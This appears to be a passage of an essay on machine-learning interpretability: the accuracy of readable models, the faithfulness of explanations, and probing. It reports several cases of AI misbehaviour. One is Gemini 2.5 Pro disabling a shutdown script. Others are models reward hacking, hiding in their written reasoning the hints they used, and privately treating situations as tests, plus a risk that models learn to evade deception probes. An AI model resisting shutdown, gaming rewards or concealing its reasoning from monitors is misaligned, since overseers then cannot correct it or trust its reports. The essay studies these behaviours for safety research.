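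In another case, researchers didn't need to examine the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added to the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Others later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

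The team also doubts that complete understanding is achievable. It thinks that networks have some readable structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. If so, how much a researcher needs to understand depends on her purpose. The readable part may be enough to explain why a model disabled a script, but to promise that the model will never do so, she would have to understand the tail as well. A reader of Gao's essay objected to the ambitious goal on similar grounds, arguing that to be certain of the answer to even one specific question, someone would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network invalidates it.

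Defenders of the ambitious goal worry that simple tools will stop working. If developers train a model until a probe stops detecting deception, the model may have learned to deceive in a way the probe misses. Nanda and colleagues warn of a similar failure, in which a lie detector scores perfectly on a benchmark by catching only statements such as "I should lie now". Another critic objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some of it to continue, but argues that the field does too much of it when dangerous systems could arrive within a few years.

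### Practical uses in 2026

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team moved in the same direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that the team had mainly pursued a full understanding of networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Reading the reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in 2025, but it may miss more in newer models.

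Anthropic has used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder, in its checks before releasing models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the description leaves out too much, the second copy can't rebuild the activation accurately. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated in some cases that the model was treating a situation as a test, although it hadn't written this, so auditors who relied on its written reasoning would have missed it.

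These descriptions are easy to read, but they come from an opaque model and share the weakness of other post-hoc explanations. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, not directly for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool did better than those without it. That result is stronger evidence than the readability of the descriptions, because the researchers knew what the agents were supposed to find.

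Other groups use internal signals to detect misbehavior. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that can detect reward hacking while the model is working. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. A probe alone can't justify the word "know" in the title, because it shows only that the activations are different when the model cheats, but that may be enough for an operator who wants to stop the cheating.

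*Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes a research system that reads the internals of agents built on language models and flags those about to do something risky. For a bank, the case for such a monitor would depend on its error rates in realistic conditions. Suppose that agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and that a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Each day the monitor would miss one dangerous action, and staff would have to look through about 1,000 false alarms to find the other nine.

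## Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Rudin's stricter rule would forbid a black box in high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Breiman thought interpretable models rarely did. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes him grading decision trees A+ for interpretability but only B for prediction. She thinks he was wrong about most tabular data with unpredictable outcomes, such as medical or loan records, but she doesn't make the same claim for images or language.

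*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older comparison in which simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The remaining predictive power can still be worth a lot of money. Schwartz and colleagues cite estimates that machine learning could reduce banks' regulatory capital requirements by 12.4% to 17%.

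### The Rashomon argument

Rudin's case rests on the Rashomon set. For a family of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, the set contains every model f for which

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ,

where L is the share of training cases a model gets wrong, "best" is the model in the family with the fewest errors, and θ is a tolerance. If the best tree is wrong 20% of the time and θ is 0.01, every tree that is wrong at most 21% of the time belongs to the set. Rudin argues that if many different models are this good, some of them are likely to be simple.

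Having many good models doesn't guarantee that one of them is simple. Training a random forest a thousand times with different random choices could produce a thousand good models, none of them readable. The argument also requires that each complex model has a simpler one nearby, meaning one that gives almost the same outputs. For example, a curve with many slight wiggles lies close to a smoother curve. If the Rashomon set includes every model within a certain distance of some complex model, and a simple model lies within that distance, the simple model is in the set too.

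*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Rudin co-wrote, tries to explain why the set is often large. It attributes this to noise, meaning that the inputs don't fully determine the outcome. For example, two borrowers may have identical records, but one loses her job and defaults.

The argument has four steps. First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases. If each case counts as 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the error rate becomes

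0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26,

and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74, or about 0.19. Second, this makes a model's score on its training data a worse guide to new cases. Semenova and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between the two, and its main term grows with √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance and n is the number of training cases. Third, an analyst who sees a large gap in validation tests switches to a simpler family, such as shallower trees. Fourth, a larger fraction of the models in that simpler family are nearly as good as its best member, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will do.

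Semenova and colleagues proved the fourth step for one kind of decision tree, under assumptions about the inputs and the quality of the good trees, and saw the same pattern in 19 datasets. When they randomly reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average.

The argument depends heavily on the third step. The fourth compares simple models only with the best simple model, so it can't show that any of them matches the best black box. The analyst has to learn that from the validation tests. The classification proofs also assume that every error counts equally, and Semenova and colleagues say it isn't clear how to extend them to measures that penalise confident errors more. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

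The amount of data matters as well as the noise, because √(σ²/n) shrinks as n grows. A bank with ten million loan records may be able to support a more complex model than one with two thousand, even if their borrowers are equally unpredictable.

### When a difference in accuracy means something

Suppose a model is right on 80% of 1,000 test cases. The standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. If a bank tests a readable model and a black box on separate samples of 1,000 cases, the margin on the difference between their scores is about 3.5 points. Scores of 80% and 82% would then be weak evidence about which model is better.

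The bank can learn more by running both models on the same 1,000 cases, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose the black box alone is right in 30 cases and the readable model alone in 10. The difference is still 2 points, but the margin is now about

1.96 × √(30 + 10) / 1,000,

or 1.2 points, so the black box probably is more accurate. If the models disagreed more often, with 110 cases in favour of the black box and 90 in favour of the readable model, the difference would be the same but the margin would be 2.8 points. Neither calculation allows for the fact that training on a different sample would have produced slightly different models, which is why careful benchmarks repeat the training on several splits of the data.

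### Tables of data

The COMPAS risk score became a standard example in this debate. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared it with simpler models on the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS, which can use 137 inputs, was right 65.4% of the time about who would be arrested again within two years. A logistic regression with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was right 66.8% of the time. Elaine Angelino, Rudin and colleagues had earlier found that a short rule list and COMPAS were both right about 66% of the time.

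These differences are too small to show that the simple models are better, but they show that the courts were getting little or no extra accuracy from a secret product. They are weaker evidence about complex models in general, since COMPAS is a black box because its formula is secret, and the formula may be fairly simple. Dressel and Farid's test of a more flexible method is more relevant. That method could fit curved boundaries between the two groups of defendants, but it was right only 65.2% of the time with seven inputs. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) cites a later study of reoffending that also found readable models as accurate as black boxes.

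Recent studies mostly compare additive models with boosted trees, which add up hundreds of small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Many use AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a defaulter, than to a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce results for the additive model they worked with, the Explainable Boosting Machine. It scored 0.928 at predicting high incomes, against 0.927 for the boosted-tree program XGBoost, and both scored 0.981 at detecting card fraud. On a heart disease dataset it scored 0.898 and XGBoost 0.851, though plain logistic regression reached 0.895.

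Those figures come from the documentation of the software that includes the Explainable Boosting Machine, so Efron's warning about favourable examples applies. The warning also applies to the insurance study, in which Laub and colleagues found that their own additive network beat the alternatives in most cases.

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets chosen from 1,053 because they represented real prediction tasks. The datasets had between 500 and 250,000 training cases. The range of settings tried for the Explainable Boosting Machine came from its developers. The paper ranks models by Elo rating. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of datasets, and a random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000.

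Elo shows how often a model wins but not by how much. For that, the benchmark has a second measure, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the model's own, averaged over datasets. One of the benchmark's tables gives these results:

| Model | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable Boosting Machine (additive model) | 1,292 | 14.4% |
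| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,569 | 6.4% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat the additive model on about 80% of datasets. The additive model should beat the default random forest on about 84%, so it clearly outperforms at least the untuned version of the method Breiman recommended. The gap in error between LightGBM and the additive model is more modest, as the averages imply that the additive model's error is roughly 7% higher. For example, if LightGBM had an AUC of 0.900 on some dataset, the additive model's would be about 0.893.

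Complex models have improved since then. *TabAbax* (November 2026) ranks 99 methods on the same 51 datasets. The top methods are networks trained in advance on other tables, which need little or no tuning for a new one. In 2025 such networks led on the smaller datasets. The November 2026 leader, Kumo-Tabular, won 94.6% of its comparisons across all 51 datasets, and its average gap to the best method was 4.4%.

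These results are hard to reconcile with Rudin's stronger claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on noisy problems because they can't. They are compatible with her weaker claim that readable models perform similarly, if a difference of 0.007 in AUC counts as similar, though a difference that small might matter to a lender with millions of customers. The leaderboard also mixes noisy datasets with cleaner ones, so it can't test her theory's prediction that the gap closes as noise increases.

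Benchmarks of this kind also leave out some advantages of readable models. Erickson and colleagues used fixed datasets, so their benchmark couldn't measure the benefit of a readable model helping experts correct the data, as in the power-grid project. Some of a black box's lead on a benchmark may also come from patterns that an expert would want to remove, like the asthma rule in the pneumonia study.

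Additive models can't represent outcomes that depend on several inputs in combination. Suppose a machine fails whenever an odd number of its three switches are on, and all eight settings are equally common. The positions of any one or two switches give no information about whether the machine will fail, so an additive model with a curve for each switch and a heat map for each pair does no better than chance. A decision tree that checks the three switches in turn is always right. Real tables rarely contain anything so extreme. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes additive models as still competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones.

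### Images and language

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and her co-authors write that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult image recognition benchmarks. But they count partly readable designs as interpretable, such as the network that compares parts of images. If such a network were equally accurate, it would show that developers can add some structure without losing accuracy, but not that a fully readable model could be as accurate.

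The loss of accuracy is clearer for language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and searched for the smallest part of the network that could do each one.

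In the sparse models, these parts were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted code equally well overall. The part that handles quotation marks uses only nine connections. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that many of the remaining weights in such models have a meaning of their own, unlike those in ordinary networks.

But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also had trouble keeping the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

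A more modest design has much smaller drawbacks. In February 2026 Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of concepts just before the model's output, much like a concept bottleneck. The team used software to label over a trillion words and word fragments of training text with some 33,000 concepts. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts, further concepts that the model formed without labels, and a remainder.

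Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without this layer. The models with the layer were slightly worse, but the gap didn't grow as training compute increased a thousandfold. The full model's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The first comparison is better evidence of the layer's effect, because the models in the second also differed in training.

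The result is encouraging, but people can read only part of the model. The layer shows which concepts raised the score of a word, but not how the rest of the network arrived at those concepts. After the later stages of training, each prediction draws on up to 32 labelled concepts and 128 unlabelled ones. Madsen and colleagues kept the uninterpreted remainder because the model was noticeably less capable without it, so in their experiment a more readable design was less accurate.

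No language model built to be interpretable comes close to the strongest systems on open-ended work such as writing software. After its main stage of training, the interpretable model Steerling-8B scored 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. A short trial of the next stage raised its score to 41.6%.

Rudin attributes the contrast between tables and other data to noise. Two patients with the same records may have different outcomes, whereas a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. This explanation works less well for language. The same opening words can continue in many ways, so predicting the next word is noisy in her sense, yet very large networks do it far better than simple models. The quantity of data probably accounts for part of this. With a trillion words, the sampling error √(σ²/n) is tiny even when the noise variance σ² is large.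 The inputs also differ, since a column in a table, such as age or number of late payments, already means something, whereas a single pixel means almost nothing until a model combines it with many others.

### Finding a simple model

Even where an accurate simple model exists, developers may not find it. For the machine with three switches, no first question reduces errors. If the data also included 17 irrelevant inputs, an algorithm that chooses one question at a time would have no basis for choosing a switch first and would probably miss the perfect tree.

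Checking every tree soon becomes impossible. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 20 × 19² × 18⁴, or about 760 million, ways to choose the questions for a full tree three levels deep. A fourth level raises this to about 5 × 10¹⁸. Newer algorithms rule out large groups of trees without checking each one, and Rudin writes that they can find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. She thinks Breiman gave trees a B for prediction because he judged them all by the ones his own step-by-step algorithm produced.

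Developers also have no reliable way to know in advance which kind of readable model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Explainable Boosting Machines and a method that searches for short formulas were best at predicting a number. When the task was to sort cases into two classes, as in most lending and medical decisions, no method was consistently ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which would do best. Methods designed to find very small models also took much longer to train.

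Black boxes can help people find accurate interpretable models by identifying useful inputs and providing an accuracy to aim for. Schwartz and colleagues trained XGBoost on loans from the Lending Club, an online lender, and used SHAP to rank its inputs. They then discarded 88.5% of the inputs, keeping the top ten, and fitted interpretable models to those. The accuracy was comparable to the black box's.

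Without such a target, a bank can't tell whether its readable model is missing something. The Rashomon argument gives reason to think a good simple model is likely to exist for noisy data, but it doesn't guarantee one, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that datasets with very few good models are easy to construct. A failed search is also weak evidence that no good readable model exists. A developer who tried one readable method before giving up could truthfully report that it did worse than the black box, so a regulator who adopted either of Rudin's rules would also have to decide how hard developers must look.

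## Whether explanations given after the fact match what the model does

A developer who keeps a black-box model needs to know whether explanations of its outputs are faithful, meaning that they match how the model produced those outputs. She can't check this directly, because if she knew how the model produced them, she wouldn't need the explanations. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) conclude that post-hoc explanations of a black box are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness, and they would rather have experts verify the outputs. But researchers have found indirect tests of faithfulness, such as damaging the model to see whether its explanations change.

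### Randomized networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting from the output. By the end, the network had lost everything it had learned, so a saliency map that depends on that learning should have changed a great deal.

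The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. This method traces the output's sensitivity back to each pixel and discards negative values on the way. The maps from the plain gradient, which keeps the negative values, did change. Integrated gradients adds up sensitivities along a path from a blank image to the real one. A viewer could still make out the bird in its map after several blocks had become random, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the randomization began.

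In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. The maps that failed these tests looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model. People who see a bird's outline highlighted can easily believe the network recognised the bird by its shape.

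*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of these checks depend on the images and the task. Its tests used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and produced a clearly different map for a network with random weights, so it passed. This weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it doesn't make judging maps by eye safer. Passing is a low standard, because a map can depend on a network's weights and still misrepresent what the network does with them.

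### When methods disagree

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real datasets in 2022. The methods often disagreed about the same prediction, including which features mattered most, in what order, and whether a feature had raised or lowered the output. Many of the data scientists they asked said they dealt with such conflicts by using rules of thumb, such as preferring a familiar method.

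Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they can make different comparisons, as in the SHAP calculations with different baselines. But a lender that must state its principal reasons for a refusal could get different reasons from different methods and pick the ones that suit it. Someone can also build a model so that its explanations hide a feature it uses.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally accurate models can rely on different correlated features, no ranking of those features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. The proof takes four lines, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. Suppose high debt and late payments nearly always occur together in a bank's records. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on debt, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on late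 payments. A ranking that stays the same for both models is wrong about one of them, so a faithful ranking has to change when the bank retrains. The bank could leave the two features unranked and report a tie, which would describe the data fairly but wouldn't tell an applicant which feature counted against her in the model that refused her.

### An impossibility theorem for local questions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, using a feature's SHAP value to predict how a small change in that feature would affect the output may be no better than guessing. An applicant may therefore be unable to tell from income's SHAP value whether a slightly higher income would reduce her risk score.

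The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline cases. It is *linear* if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

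An invented example shows why these properties cause problems. Three models estimate a loan applicant's risk of default from income alone. Half the bank's past applicants earned £20,000 and half earned £60,000, and the new applicant earns £30,000.

| Model | Risk at £20,000 | At £29,000 | At £30,000 | At £31,000 | At £60,000 | Income's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
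| B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

All three models give the applicant a risk of 0.30 and past applicants an average risk of 0.25, so completeness requires income's share to be 0.05 in each. But an extra £1,000 would lower her risk under model A, raise it under model B and leave it unchanged under model C. She can't tell from the share which of these would happen. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, because an input that doesn't interact with the others gets the same share as it would if it were the only input.

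Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart. Suppose the test is meant to flag models in which extra income raises the risk. Its sensitivity is the probability that it flags such a model, and its specificity is the probability that it doesn't flag a model in which extra income lowers the risk, each calculated for the model on which the test does worst. The theorem is that

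specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A test with a sensitivity of 80% therefore has a specificity of at most 20%. Ignoring the attribution and flagging 80% of models at random would do at least as well.

The theorem applies only when the input can vary around the applicant's value and the baseline includes cases outside the range she is asking about, as the past applicants do here. The family of models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near her value with a wide choice of behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere. For linear models, attributions do answer her question.

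The theorem is about the worst case, so networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether higher values raised the output. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were little better than chance at predicting this. LIME and the plain gradient did much better on some of the tables, probably because they describe the model's behaviour close to the case in question. No method did well on images, where the test was hard because each input was a single pixel.

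Like the SHAP shares calculated earlier, income's share of 0.05 is a correct comparison with past applicants, but it doesn't predict what would happen if her income changed. The theorem doesn't apply to someone who can query the model directly. The bank can enter £31,000 instead of £30,000 and see what happens to the score. Counterfactual explanations come from queries of this kind, so the theorem doesn't apply to them either. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough queries will reveal whether an input affects the output, if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. When several inputs vary together, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For ten pixels, they calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90% of real effects without any false alarms.

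### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answers when asked. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested such explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained them. Other language models then predicted the original model's answer for a case that differed in one or two details from the one it had judged, first without the explanation and then with it.

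The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score would be 30%, because they would have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Some of the shortfall arises because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, but this accounted for less than half of it in the two models the researchers checked.

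The explanations therefore contain information about how the models behave, but most of it doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only two to four percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family). An outsider who sees a model's answer can apparently guess most of its explanation.

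Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Its stated principle implied that it would continue again, though the sex of the victims would have predicted the swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. Such cases were not typical. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations misled most often about education and occupation, and no more than usual about race or sex. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models mostly struggle to put the relevant reasoning into words, rather than hide bias.

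### Reasoning written before the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this should be a better record of how they reached the answer than an explanation written later. To test whether the written reasoning is faithful, researchers usually give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor prefers B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, so a faithful account should mention the hint.

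Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. Across the kinds of hint, the share ranged from 35.5% when models were told that they had chosen the option in an earlier conversation to 79.4% when the hint came from a stolen answer key.

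Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Young based the test on a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the figures were lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Models that had learned in training to exploit a hint for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit, the model had changed, or the judge applied a looser standard. Two ways of judging the same responses gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for estimating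 how often a model's reasoning is faithful.

The hints in these tests are also easier to spot than many real influences. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. The researchers counted how often an answer followed the preference but the reasoning never mentioned a decision to tailor it. For every model, this was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the information came through a tool. All 15 models were also less likely to mention the decision when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or browsing history than when a summary stated it. Telling the models that a monitor would review their reasoning didn't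 reliably help.

This matters to anyone who supervises AI agents by reading their reasoning, because agents get much of their information through tools. In the same study, a second language model tried to detect tailored answers. Also showing it the reasoning improved its AUC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the preference came through a tool.

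*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. A model's written steps behind opposite answers were 96% as similar as those behind matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. If nearly the same steps can precede either answer, the steps can't have determined which answer the model gave, although a measure of overall similarity could miss a small but decisive change in wording.

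### The addition example

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some of its features computed a rough total of about 92, and others computed that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But when someone asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

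The model's explanation of addition is plausible and would be a good way to teach a child, but it doesn't describe what the researchers found inside the network. The model presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately during training.

The kind of test that Mayne and colleagues used wouldn't expose this false explanation. Carrying the one and combining an estimate with a last digit give the same total whenever both work, so someone who believed the explanation would still predict the model's answers correctly. Such tests measure whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour, which is a weaker standard than whether it matches the computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds a similar gap in tests of written reasoning. Most of these tests alter the input or one of the steps and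 check whether the answer changes, so they may miss a model that reaches its answer through computation it never writes down.

How much a mismatch between the explanation and the model's real method matters depends on the purpose. An accountant who wants to know whether the model can add needs only its error rate. Someone who wants to know which sums it will get wrong has more use for the real method. If the model's estimate were too far off, it would put the wrong tens digit in front of a correct last digit, which is not a typical mistake for someone who carries.

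### From explanation to experiment

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept most of these findings. Fleisher, who compared such explanations to idealized scientific models, already allowed for them to be partly false. An unfaithful explanation can still suggest a hypothesis that people can test by changing the input.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this procedure. In one case, a user had asked the language model Gemma-3-27B to explain a short animation program. The program contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually got this range wrong, and in the example the researchers quote, it answered 2 to 9.

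A second model, acting as the investigator, suggested that the input names had caused Gemma's error. A reader would expect "max" and "min" to be the limits of the range, but the arithmetic doesn't treat them that way. To test this, the investigator gave the inputs the neutral names "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones. "Upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

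This is convincing evidence that the names caused the error, and nobody had to trust the investigator's explanation to accept it. Repeating each version was important because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. In the car dilemma, each model answered each version only once, so some of the switches that Mayne and colleagues recorded may have happened by chance. The Gemma experiment doesn't show how the names caused the error inside the network, but a programmer doesn't need to know that to avoid the error.

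If the experiment provides the evidence, an explanation is useful mainly for deciding which experiment to run, and a guess might work equally well. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with three tools that describe a network's activations, including the natural language autoencoder. They showed an AI system a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. The system did no better with the tools than with the conversation alone. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but included the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed. Karvonen and colleagues also found that, in all four published cases they examined where the autoencoder had suggested the cause of some odd behaviour, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

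Explanations can also mislead. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour in free text, the explanations helped weaker systems predict what the models would do. But they misled stronger systems, because they contained specific, confident and often wrong claims about what would change the behaviour. Testing such claims takes a developer a little time and costs a dollar or two per investigation. A refused applicant usually can't rerun the bank's model, so she has to take the explanation on trust unless the bank tests it for her.

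Some explanations are hard to test even with full access to the model. Auditors may suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, even though nothing it wrote mentions one. They can remove the signs of a test from the prompt, but that may also change the task, and if the model then behaves differently, they won't know which change was responsible.

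## Whether a network's internal parts have readable meanings

Researchers could tell that Claude 3.5 Haiku had misdescribed its own arithmetic because they had found features in the network for a rough total and for a last digit. That finding depends on whether they labeled those features correctly. Calling a network readable can mean that people can label its parts, that they understand how the parts interact, or that they can predict what the network will do in new cases. A bank might correctly label one unit in its network "late payments" and still not know how that unit's output combines with income, or how the network would score an applicant unlike any in its records.

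### What a successful probe proves

A probe that predicts applicants' sex from a layer's activations may succeed because the network represents sex or because the probe learned the task itself, since a flexible enough probe can learn to predict almost anything. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to distinguish these cases. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels. Because the labels were random, a probe could predict them only by memorising which label went with which word.

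| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The neural network was slightly better than the linear probe at parts of speech, but it learned the meaningless labels almost as well, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo, and the linear probe's score is better evidence. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on parts of speech and on the meaningless labels *selectivity*. Measuring it also changed their comparison of ELMo's layers. A linear probe on the second layer was a little less accurate than one on the first, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points.

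The bank could run a similar check by giving each occupation a random label. If its probe learned those labels nearly as well as it learned applicants' sex, the probe might have learned in its own training that most nurses are women.

Selectivity still doesn't show that a network uses the information. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2020 with *amnesic probing*, which removes the information and checks whether the network's behaviour changes. They trained a linear probe with weights w and subtracted the part of each activation a that lay along w:

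a′ = a − (w·a / w·w) w.

A new probe can often find the same property along another direction, so they repeated the step until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common answer, and then ran the rest of the network.

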